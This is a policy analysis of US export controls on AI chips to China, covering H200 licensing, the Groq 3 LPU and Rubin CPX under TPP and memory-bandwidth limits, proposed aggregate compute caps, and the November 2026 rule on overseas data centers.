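Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The January rule instead uses the export regulations' definition of a military user, so being on the list does not automatically disqualify a buyer. Still, it is awkward for the Commerce Department to approve large sales to companies that the Defense Department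 links to China's military.

The quality of the reviews is also in doubt. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, based on three unnamed people, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, adds that Kessler sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. If these reports are right, a chip below the ceilings was likely to be approved, so the ceilings mattered more than they should have in a case-by-case system.

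China, meanwhile, kept most of the chips out. In January, its customs service temporarily stopped clearing H200s, and officials reportedly told companies to buy them only when necessary. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by July more Chinese companies had American licenses but deliveries were still negligible. In August, China let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American license was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

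Hong Kong suited both governments' rules because it is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under American export controls. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If that had paid for all 600,000 H200s, each would have cost $4,000, less than half the price of the much weaker H20. Either Nvidia recorded most of the H200 sales in another period, it had not yet sold the chips, or the estimate is too high.

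On November 17, Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, a small part of what BIS had approved. That is nearly five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and each has about the same arithmetic speed as DeepSeek's H800s. If the work divided perfectly among them, 10,000 H200s could repeat that training run in 12 days.

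## 2026: chips built for one stage of inference

The January 2026 ceilings cover arithmetic speed and DRAM bandwidth. Two months later, Nvidia presented the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), an inference chip that has no DRAM attached directly to it but reads its memory 31 times as fast as an H200 does. It does only part of the work of running a model, and ordinary AI chips do the rest. Nvidia had also announced the Rubin CPX, a cheaper chip for prefill alone. Rules written for chips that handle every stage of inference are hard to apply to either one.

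### Why split the work?

Prefill mostly needs arithmetic and decode mostly needs memory bandwidth, so a chip that is good at both leaves expensive hardware idle during each stage. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* calls it a waste to run prefill on a chip with a lot of HBM.

Nvidia's Rubin CPX shows why a prefill chip can do without HBM. It is designed to perform 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second but has only about 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, from the GDDR7 memory used in gaming cards. In prefill, a conventional model performs two operations per parameter for each token of the prompt. A 4-bit parameter takes up half a byte, so each token requires four operations per byte of parameters. A prompt of 2,500 tokens is therefore enough to keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. With 8 terabytes per second of HBM, 625 tokens would be enough, but prompts longer than 2,500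 tokens would run no faster. AI agents' prompts can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so agents rarely need HBM for prefill.

Decode can be split further into its two main parts, attention and the expert layers. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, point out that bigger batches make the expert layers more efficient but barely help attention, because each user has a separate cache. In Nvidia's system, ordinary AI chips handle prefill and attention, LPUs handle the expert layers, and the two kinds of chip exchange data for every token. ByteDance had divided decode in the same way between H20 and L40S chips.

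Nvidia also had a supply reason. Samsung makes the LPU on a production line that Nvidia's other AI chips don't use, and the LPU needs no HBM. Nvidia can therefore sell LPUs without giving up scarce memory or capacity at TSMC.

### The Groq 3 LPU and its small memory

In late 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, an AI chip startup, and hired most of its staff. Reuters put the deal at $17 billion, while Patel and colleagues put it at $20 billion. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that the LPU systems were in full production. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (2026) named the cloud company Nebius as the first customer.

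The LPU keeps its data in SRAM (static random-access memory), which sits on the processor die among the arithmetic circuits. SRAM is fast but takes up a lot of space, because it usually needs six transistors for each bit, while DRAM needs one transistor and a capacitor. Nvidia lists the LPU's SRAM at 150 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 500 megabytes of capacity, compared with 4.8 terabytes per second and 141 gigabytes for the H200's memory. The LPU's die is already close to the largest that chip-making machines can print, so Nvidia could not make it much larger to fit more SRAM.

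The 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. It needs 140 LPUs for the parameters and 11 more for the cache of a single 32,000-token conversation. Nvidia sells the chips in racks of 256, and each rack holds 128 gigabytes. With the model loaded, a rack has room for 11 such conversations, while one H200 has room for 13. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would fill 1,342 LPUs, or more than five racks, but would fit on five H200s.

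In return, the buyer gets faster output. If the 140 chips read their shares of the 70-billion-parameter model one after another, generating a token would take about 467 microseconds, not counting the time to pass data between chips. A single user would get about 2,100 tokens per second, compared with 69 on an H200. Engineers can increase this speed by splitting each layer across many chips that work at the same time.

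The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested a rack with the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4. According to NVIDIA, the rack produced a median of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000-token prompts. Each token therefore took about 290 microseconds, but the chips together can read their entire SRAM in 3.3 microseconds. A single user's request uses only a small part of the rack's bandwidth because each layer must wait for the one before it and the chips must exchange results.

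The rack is much worse at serving many people cheaply. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that one rack can decode 11,000 tokens per second with the same model, or only 43 per chip. It adds that total efficiency falls as a company moves more work to LPUs. LPUs make the most sense for customers who will pay for very fast answers.

### Is there still a Rubin CPX?

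No prefill chip of this kind is on sale, and reports conflict on whether one is coming. Nvidia had planned to release the Rubin CPX at the end of 2026. In March, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) noted the chip was missing from the company's annual presentation, which featured the Groq chips instead. Nvidia vice president Ian Buck then said the company had postponed the idea, not dropped it, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*.

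In September, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said that Nvidia had restarted the Rubin CPX project with a different design and would begin production in early 2027. Li Jia's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, a Chinese-language report, describes the new design as having 168 gigabytes of HBM4 instead of GDDR7, NVLink at 1 to 1.5 terabytes per second, and nearly the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's standard Rubin chip. But on November 17, HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reported that Nvidia had confirmed the cancellation at a supercomputing conference. The project's status remains unclear, because the more recent report comes from one small outlet and Kuo's account relies on industry sources.

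### Which limits cover these chips?

The table applies each parameter to the LPU and to both versions of the Rubin CPX. It assumes that the LPU's die is about 860 square millimeters, that the original CPX had one die of at most that size, and that the redesign has two. It also assumes that the original CPX had no NVLink and relied on an ordinary connection to the host computer.

| Parameter or rule | Groq 3 LPU | Rubin CPX, original design | Rubin CPX, reported redesign |
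|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 9,600 | 80,000 | About 130,000 |
| Performance density | About 11 | At least 93 | Over 70 |
| Total DRAM bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 0 | 2,000 | Over 2,000 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 2,500 | About 256 | At least 1,000 |
| Contains HBM? | No | No | Yes |
| October 2022 limits | License needed | No license needed | License needed |
| October 2023 limits, still in force | License needed | License needed | License needed |
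| April 2025 limits | License needed (links, sum) | License needed (memory, sum) | License needed (memory, sum) |
| January 2026 review ceilings | Below both | Above the TPP ceiling | Above the TPP ceiling |

The current license requirement covers the LPU. It performs 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 9,600, twice the 3A090 limit. Even Groq's first chip, from 2020, would need a license. Patel and colleagues put its speed at 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 6,000.

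The LPU's DRAM bandwidth is zero under BIS's definition. The January rule counts traffic between the processor and "dynamic random access memory (DRAM) ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips), and SRAM on the processor die is neither DRAM nor a separate chip. An LPU can reach some ordinary DRAM in the same server through a helper chip, but the link to that chip carries only about 12.5 gigabytes per second each way, and exporters can count that link's bandwidth as interconnect bandwidth.

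The Groq 3 LPU has less than half the TPP allowed by the review ceilings and no DRAM bandwidth, so on these figures it would qualify for case-by-case review more easily than an H200. Other parts of the policy may still rule it out. The Bureau of Industry and Security may require a chip to have been on sale in the United States in January 2026, and the Groq 3 was not. The volume cap would also apply.

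The original CPX has the opposite profile. TPP easily covers it because prefill depends on the arithmetic throughput that TPP measures. A limit on bandwidth alone would be nearly useless. If Nvidia had cut the chip's memory bandwidth from 2,000 to 1,390 gigabytes per second, it would have passed all three April 2025 tests, with combined memory and I/O bandwidth of about 1,646 gigabytes per second. The prompt length needed to keep its arithmetic units busy would have risen from 2,500 tokens to about 3,600, which matters little for a chip intended for long prompts.

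Neither the presence nor the absence of HBM is a reliable sign. Two of the three designs lack it, and Kuo's account suggests that even a prefill chip may gain it between versions.

### Could Nvidia redesign the LPU to comply?

The LPU has far more arithmetic capacity than it needs to serve a single user. Its SRAM can supply 150 trillion 8-bit parameters per second, and decode for one user requires two operations per parameter, or 300 trillion operations per second, which corresponds to a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia could disable three quarters of the arithmetic capacity, bringing the TPP just under 2,400, and in theory lose almost no single-user speed. The performance density would be about 2.8, below the limit of 3.2, so one such chip would be outside 3A090. It would perform worse when serving several users at once and when computing attention over long conversations.

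The April 2025 letters would still cover the chip because of its links. Slower links may not hurt much when a system serves one user, though link speed is a natural thing to limit because SRAM designs need many connected chips. For the 70-billion-parameter model, if each exchange moves 8,192 16-bit numbers (about 16 kilobytes) per chip, sending them takes 13 nanoseconds at the current speed and would take 30 nanoseconds if Nvidia cut the links to just under 1,100 gigabytes per second. With two exchanges in each of 80 layers, the slower links would add less than 3 microseconds per token. Nvidia explains that for small batches, the fixed delay before each transfer matters more than the time to send the data.

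The circuit board is a bigger obstacle, because TPP adds up across a board and Nvidia's design puts many LPUs on each one. Nvidia describes trays of eight, while Patel and colleagues expect 16 in the production version, all wired directly to one another. Eight of the slower chips would have a combined TPP of about 19,000. Nvidia could give each chip its own board, but signals would then travel farther, and the LPU depends on short, predictable delays.

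It could also weaken the chips much more. A board of eight LPUs, each with a TPP just under 600, would total less than 4,800, and its large combined die area would keep the density around 0.7, below the limit of 1.6 for that range. Each chip could use 37.5 trillion parameters per second. That is a quarter of what its SRAM can supply, but more than nine times what an H20 can read from memory at 8 bits. The buyer would need 18 of these boards just to hold the 70-billion-parameter model.

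A compliant SRAM chip is therefore possible in theory. It would take a lot of advanced silicon per customer, and nobody has shown that it would sell. But the SRAM makes compliance easier because it lowers performance density, as a larger cache does.

### Reports of a Groq chip for China

In mid-March 2026, Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing a version of its Groq chips for the Chinese market, citing two people familiar with the matter (The Standard, *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*). One source said the chips were not downgraded or designed specially for China but could be adapted to different systems (TrendForce, *NVIDIA's China-Ready LPUs Could Launch as Early as May; H200 Production Restarts*, 2026). Within days, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the report "totally false" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a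 custom version of Groq*, 2026).

A second report came in August, when The Information, citing two Nvidia employees, wrote that the company would begin shipping small batches of an LPU to China by the end of the year and that several customers had already ordered it. Nvidia had reportedly changed its software so that the LPU could work with processors available in China, because it could not sell its Vera Rubin systems there. Nvidia replied that the story was incorrect, that there was "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap", and that it had no LPU sales in China, according to Business Today's *Nvidia Denies China AI Chip Rollout Report* (2026).

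The August denial doesn't rule out selling a standard LPU to China, which would not be a "China-specific" product and is close to what the March report described. Huang's denial was broader. A standard LPU needs a license, so the chip could be both undiminished and compliant with export rules, as reported, only if Nvidia meant to apply for a license. The anonymous sources conflict with the two denials, so it isn't possible to say what Nvidia planned. A sale in 2026 looks unlikely, because by November Nvidia had stopped shipping even the H200s that the US government had approved.

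The detail about software matters whether or not the product existed, because Chinese companies already own many H20s, which are good at attention for models with conventional caches. LPUs could take over the expert layers. An official who judged the LPU alone would see that it can't hold even a small language model, but miss what it adds to hardware already in China.

### Counting bandwidth from all memory

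Extending the DRAM bandwidth limit to every kind of memory would rank the RTX 4090, a gaming card, above the H100, because the limit would also count the fast SRAM that all processors contain. An H100 has 132 blocks of arithmetic circuits, each of which can read 128 bytes per clock cycle from its own small SRAM, for a total of roughly 30 terabytes per second. The RTX 4090 has 128 similar blocks and a faster clock, so its total is about 41 terabytes per second.

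The LPU stands out because its fast memory is big enough to hold a useful share of a model. BIS could instead limit how fast a chip can repeatedly read a fixed amount of stored data, say 250 megabytes. The H100 and the RTX 4090 can't keep that much on the die, so they would have to fetch it from DRAM and would score about 3.4 and 1 terabytes per second, while the LPU would score 150. Under this limit, it also wouldn't matter whether a memory counts as a cache, a buffer or something else.

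Manufacturers could respond by putting 240 megabytes on each chip. Buyers would need about twice as many chips, but that is a smaller problem for a design that already links hundreds of chips than for an H200. Some of AMD's server processors have more than a gigabyte of cache, so a rule like this would also need an exemption for general-purpose processors.

Part of the gap may close without a new definition. Patel and colleagues report that a later LPU, the LP40, will have DRAM bonded directly onto the processor, with only slightly less bandwidth than SRAM. BIS's definition includes DRAM chips wherever they are located, so the LP40's DRAM bandwidth would count, and it would probably be far above the ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

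### Measuring tokens per second

A regulator could measure how fast hardware runs a model, regardless of its internal design. The test would cover hardware that uses SRAM, HBM or anything engineers invent later. The laboratories that test chips under the January 2026 policy could run it.

But the result depends on the test. On the LPU rack, Gemma 4 produced a median of 3,382 tokens per second with prompts of 10,000 tokens, and 4,767 in a separate set of coding tasks that NVIDIA ran itself. The same model on the same kind of system was 41 percent faster in the second test, so it would have exceeded a threshold of 4,000 tokens per second in that test but not in the first.

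BIS would also have to decide how many chips to test. One LPU can't run Gemma 4, so a test of single chips would give it a score of zero. A test of whole racks would require a rule about how many chips make up a system, and exporters could get around that rule by selling smaller systems for customers to join together later. The number of users matters just as much, because a test with one user would favor LPUs and a test with hundreds would favor ordinary AI chips. BIS would therefore need at least one test of each kind, plus a separate test for prefill.

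Software is the easiest thing to manipulate. A manufacturer could submit a chip with slow software and release a faster version after the export. This could happen without any cheating, because software for new chips normally improves. TPP avoids this problem because better software can't raise it.

For these reasons, measured speed would make a poor threshold for a license requirement, since a manufacturer needs to know in advance whether its chip requires a license. It would be more useful in license review. Officials could ask the laboratory to run several current models, with one user and with many, and compare the results with those of chips already approved. An LPU that looks harmless under the DRAM bandwidth ceiling would stand out in these tests. Because no single score would decide the outcome, a manufacturer would also gain less by tuning its chip to the test.

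## 2025 and 2026: limits on total computing power

Nearly all the limits so far apply to one chip or one circuit board. A buyer who can't get strong chips can link a larger number of weak ones. US officials and members of Congress have therefore also tried to limit total computing power in a single machine, data center or country. Most of their proposals measure only arithmetic performance, usually as total processing performance (TPP).

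### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

The best-known example of linking weaker chips is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. The table compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, using SemiAnalysis's figures.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (quadrillion operations per second) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
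| Memory capacity (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Links between chips, each way (terabytes per second) | 134 | 65 | 2.1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

One 910C has less than a third of a Blackwell chip's arithmetic speed and 40 percent of its memory bandwidth, but Huawei's system has more of both in total because it contains more than five times as many chips. Its advantage is larger in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed, which suits decode. Huawei reported that each 910C produced 1,943 tokens per second in decode with DeepSeek's R1 model. Under somewhat different test conditions, the H20s described earlier produced about 714 and the H100s about 2,800.

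The 910C's TPP is about 12,480, more than twice the 3A090 limit of 4,800. Matching the NVL72's arithmetic throughput would take about 1,200 H20s, which are below the 2023 limits, and together they would have more than eight times the rack's memory bandwidth.

### What linking weaker chips costs

Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same amount of arithmetic and 1.8 times as much for the same memory bandwidth. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity for arithmetic costs about $220,000 a year per system. That is not much for a machine that costs millions, provided the buyer can get enough power.

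The links are harder to build. Nvidia connects its 72 chips with copper cables inside one rack. Huawei's chips fill many racks, too far apart for copper at these speeds, so the system needs 6,912 optical transceivers (18 per chip), which convert electrical signals to light and back. If each transceiver lasted a million hours on average, one would still fail about every six days.

Using more chips also requires more components. With eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) per chip, a CloudMatrix contains 3,072 stacks and an NVL72 contains 576. Huawei uses about 3.2 times as many stacks for the same computing power, and HBM is the component it has the most trouble getting. The control on HBM therefore makes it harder for Huawei to compensate for weak processors by using more of them.

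Some work also slows down when more chips share it. In the earlier example of tensor parallelism, eight chips split a layer, and each spent 0.50 microseconds per token on arithmetic and 0.29 on sending data. Suppose a company replaces them with 16 chips that have half the arithmetic speed and half the link speed. Each chip now does half as much arithmetic at half the speed, so the arithmetic still takes 0.50 microseconds. But each chip sends slightly more data over a link half as fast, which takes 0.61 microseconds. The layer takes about 40 percent longer, although the total arithmetic speed is the same. Huawei avoided much of this problem by giving its chips faster links, relative to their arithmetic speed, than Nvidia's chips have.

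Inference is much easier to split across servers than training. A company can put a complete copy of a 70-billion-parameter model on each eight-chip server and send different users to different servers. The servers never need to communicate, so doubling their number doubles the output. The objection that buyers can make up for weak chips by buying more of them is therefore strongest for inference on models of moderate size.

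### "Whack-a-Chip"

In *Whack-a-Chip*, the 2024 paper on Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model, Gupta and colleagues argue that limits on hardware are futile. They write that Chinese companies still obtain restricted chips through stockpiles, smugglers, subsidiaries and cloud rentals, and that better software lets those companies train leading models on permitted chips.

Their main evidence that Tencent used H20s is Tencent's own notes, but they also looked for clues in the training code. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips and a number format that Nvidia chips have supported only since the A100 generation. It also turns on direct data exchange between servers, in a form that Nvidia reserves for data center chips. These clues rule out AMD chips, older Nvidia chips and gaming cards, but they are as consistent with an A100 or H100 as with an H20, so the H20 claim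 still depends on Tencent's notes.

There is also little evidence of how many restricted chips Tencent had. Tencent had named A100s in connection with an image model, and researchers linked to the company used eight H100s for a video game model. Eight H100s show that some restricted chips got through the controls, but not that Tencent had enough for a large training run.

Gupta and colleagues list software techniques that make limited hardware go further, such as mixtures of experts, numbers stored in fewer bits and dividing a model's training data structures among many chips. The bigger problem with the software argument is that American companies can use all of these techniques on better hardware. If a technique doubles what both an H20 and an H100 can do, the H100 keeps the same relative advantage. Software may still make a permitted chip good enough for a particular dangerous use. That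 is a serious objection if the government aims to prevent that use, but a weaker one if it aims to keep China behind.

The paper also says the H20 offers three quarters of the H100's performance. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H20 offers only 15 percent, so the limits hinder training far more than the paper suggests.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has questioned Tencent's notes, but there are few other published replies to the paper. DeepSeek's experience also counts against the paper's argument. Its engineers are among the best at getting performance out of limited hardware, yet they wrote that policy constraints kept their cluster small. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), in a letter to the commerce secretary, cited a Financial Times report that DeepSeek later failed to train a new model on Huawei chips because of persistent technical problems. Gupta and colleagues themselves expect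 software to be the biggest hurdle for Chinese chips.

In one of their examples, Nvidia's driver software stops RTX 4090 gaming cards from exchanging data directly with each other, although the hardware can do it. In 2024 a startup called Tiny Corp released a modified driver that removed the block. A limit that exists only in software does little to stop buyers who want to combine many cheap cards.

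Gupta and colleagues propose that, instead of tightening hardware limits, the US government identify harmful uses of AI, write benchmarks for them, and train its own models on restricted hardware to estimate what China can do. Officials would then learn whether a threshold still matters, but this work would not by itself stop anyone from buying chips.

### The supercomputer rule of 2022

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has limited total computing power in one respect, by requiring a license for many chips and computers, including some outside 3A090, if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS updated this rule in October 2023 but did not replace it with a limit on total processing performance (TPP).

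The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. At the height of a typical server rack, that volume covers 6,400 square feet of floor. The definition does not include memory bandwidth or the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI models mostly use.

Whether a cluster of H20s qualifies depends on how one counts:

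| Type of arithmetic | One H20 (trillion operations per second) | H20s needed to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1 | 100,000 |
| Ordinary 32-bit | 44 | About 4,550 |
| TF32 | 74 | About 2,700 |

TF32 is an Nvidia format for AI work. The chip accepts 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying, so people can reasonably disagree about whether TF32 is 32-bit arithmetic.

IFP argued in 2025 that Tencent's H20 cluster very likely broke the supercomputer rule. It estimated that training Hunyuan-Large would have taken four to nine months on 2,700 H20s, which is almost exactly the limit if TF32 counts. This supports IFP's argument because a company in a hurry would probably have used more chips. But if only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic counts, Tencent could have used 4,500 H20s and stayed below the limit. Whether TF32 counts matters even more for the cluster of 2,048 H800s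 on which DeepSeek trained V3. That cluster reaches about 137 quadrillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, well under the limit, and about 1,014 quadrillion in TF32, five times the limit.

The volume condition is easier to meet. At 32 chips per rack, 2,700 H20s need about 85 racks, which take up roughly 8,800 cubic feet, not counting aisles. Tencent would have had to spread them far apart to escape the definition that way. The exporter's knowledge is harder to prove, because a company that sells chips to a cloud provider may not know how the buyer will arrange them, and the buyer can add chips later. The April 2025 letters avoided these questions by requiring a license to ship the H20 anywhere in China.

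### National allowances

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, set limits on total imported computing power by country. It let 18 close allies import AI chips without limit and kept the existing restrictions on China. Most other countries could import 790 million TPP each through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, though companies with special approval could bring in more. The framework also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

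A national cap on total computing power handles large numbers of weak chips better than a limit on each chip does, at least for chips that count toward the cap. A country limited to 790 million TPP cannot get more total TPP by buying smaller chips. But chips outside 3A090, such as the H20, did not count toward the cap, and neither did small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or about 1,700 H100s. A smuggler could have tried to collect a large number of chips through many small buyers.

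The unit also let countries choose chips with more memory. A country that used its whole allowance on H200s would get the same total computing power as one that used it on H100s, but 43 percent more memory bandwidth.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the framework. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the older license requirement for Chinese companies' operations abroad stayed in force. BIS did not formally remove most of the framework until November 2026. Until then, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure which of its clarifications of earlier guidance still applied.

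### A threshold that moves with Chinese production

In an August 2025 letter, Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed tying chip export limits to what China can make. Under his proposal, American companies could sell China chips at most marginally better than the best ones it could produce "at a commercially relevant scale". US intelligence agencies would assess Chinese production each year, and BIS would use the results to set limits on TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth.

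Moolenaar also proposed capping China's total computing power at 10 percent of the American total, counting both imported and Chinese-made chips. He warned that without a cap, the United States could suffer "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". Chinese companies that rented chips from US cloud providers would face the same threshold, and the providers would keep logs and block attempts to train frontier models.

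Fixed limits grow stricter relative to the best chips each year, whether or not China advances. A moving threshold would solve this problem and preserve some demand for American chips in China. But a threshold slightly above Huawei's 910C would come close to allowing the H100, which BIS has restricted since 2022. On paper, the 910C has 79 percent of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed and 96 percent of its memory bandwidth. These specifications probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, since Epoch AI puts its best chip at about half of an H100, so the threshold would depend heavily on how chips are assessed.

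The production estimates are just as uncertain. Moolenaar cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make up to 200,000 Ascend chips domestically in 2025, while SemiAnalysis projected shipments of 805,000, many of them with foreign-made dies. He also writes that American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips that year. If those chips averaged an H100's TPP, 10 percent of their total would be about 22 billion TPP. China could then import about 1.2 million H200s after subtracting 200,000 910Cs, or about 760,000 after subtracting 805,000.

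Moolenaar doesn't say which unit the cap would use. If BIS counted only TPP, China could fill the space left by the lower Huawei estimate with 8.3 million H20s. Together, those chips would have about 70 percent as much memory bandwidth as all 14 million American chips. Nvidia is unlikely to make that many, and the per-chip bandwidth threshold might exclude the H20. Still, a 10 percent cap could allow China far more than 10 percent of American capacity for some kinds of inference.

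### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

The limit on total computing power that BIS finally adopted applies to data centers. BIS says its interim final rule, in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centers to get around controls on physical shipments. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the bureau had reaffirmed in 2014 that cloud computing was outside the export rules. The new rule narrows that position but doesn't abandon it, because the license requirement applies to the chips and not to the rental itself.

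Exporters now need a license to send restricted chips to any foreign data center that they know will provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another embargoed country or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will review applications case by case. If a data center begins providing this service after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs the license. Data centers that already provided the service must get one within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions.

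The rule sets its threshold in units of computing power. Both law firms report that a volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP, added up over one data center or several linked ones. That is about 757 H200s, 300 of the fastest B200s or 214 B300s. It would take five NVL72 racks to exceed the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP. A company limited to 12 million would need about five months to repeat that training, if the work divided perfectly among its chips.

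Morrison Foerster explains that the rule covers chips in 3A090 and computers that contain them, but not HBM sold separately. The rule has no exemption for foreign-made equipment that contains only a small share of American parts. Because the H20 is outside 3A090, the rule does not stop a foreign data center from filling its building with H20s and renting them to Chinese customers.

Data centers count as linked if they share resources, balance work and copy data among themselves as a unified whole. This definition fits training, which needs chips that communicate constantly, better than it fits inference. A Chinese company could rent 11 million TPP from each of ten unconnected operators, run a copy of its model with each and direct users to whichever had room. Each operator would probably stay under the threshold, although the company would have 110 million TPP in total. Morrison Foerster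 suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest, and expects companies to comment on how BIS adds up the totals.

BIS also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user, because it considers them less dangerous. But a chip used to recommend videos can also run or train a language model. The exemption depends on how the customer uses the chip, which BIS cannot determine from TPP or any other hardware measure.

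In the same rule, BIS made it harder to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is restricted when the chip's designer is in a country that faces a license requirement. BIS also warned that it might impose import restrictions or new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. The rule's new license requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries does not apply when the buyer belongs to an American company and the exporter files reports.

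The rule followed months of reports about smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China (Tang 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*). The Commerce Department then put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List, but the listing may still let them get weaker chips (Shilov 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

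Any limit on a total depends on knowing where the chips are. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips that together use more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s, or more than a thousand times the rule's threshold. Part of their evidence is that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Some of the gap is innocent, because China records imports by where they were made and Taiwan records exports by where it ships them. Nanos and colleagues infer from the servers' high prices that many of them contain AI chips.

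They also report that the rule quickly affected legal business. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. But Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, because no export takes place if the chips stay in the country.

### Two fleets with the same TPP

These totals, like the 2023 limits on single chips, raise the question of whether TPP measures capacity for inference. Suppose one data center has 757 H100s and another has 5,067 H20s, so that each has just under 12 million TPP. Both use groups of eight chips to serve the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections to users with 32,000-token conversations. The table adds a third fleet, made up of H200s.

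| Fleet | Total memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Maximum decode output (tokens per second) | Compared with H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s | 2,536 | About 430,000 | 1.0 |
| 757 H200s | 3,634 | About 650,000 | 1.5 |
| 5,067 H20s | 20,268 | About 3.5 million | 8.1 |

The H20 fleet can produce eight times as many tokens as the H100 fleet, mostly because it has eight times the memory bandwidth. The H200 fleet's advantage over the H100 fleet comes entirely from memory. A regulator who looked only at TPP would consider all three fleets equal.

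These are theoretical limits for a model with conventional attention. DeepSeek's R1 needs more arithmetic during decode, so its total output can instead be estimated by multiplying the output per chip measured in the earlier tests by the number of chips in each fleet. The H100 fleet would then produce about 2.1 million tokens per second and the H20 fleet about 3.6 million, or 1.7 times as many. Equal TPP is a much better guide to decode capacity when arithmetic is the bottleneck. If each H20 costs 35 percent as much as an H100, the H20 fleet would cost more than twice as much as the H100 fleet. Its chips would use nearly four times as much power.

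Adding up TPP can also understate the usefulness of older chips. The 214 B300s that fit under the November threshold have only about 1,700 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, less than half as much as 757 H200s. A Chinese company that rents computing power mainly for decode may therefore do better with older chips. The volume cap on H200 exports has the same problem, because the Bureau of Industry and Security also adds up TPP for that cap.

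BIS could also limit total memory bandwidth and require a license above either limit. A limit of 2,550 terabytes per second, for example, would allow the 757 H100s but only 531 H200s, and it would allow 637 H20s if BIS extended the rule to them. Bandwidth is as easy to add up as TPP, and exporters already report it when they apply to sell H200s. But if BIS counted only DRAM bandwidth, the new limit would miss Nvidia's LPUs, which have none. A data center could hold 1,250 of them within 12 million TPP.
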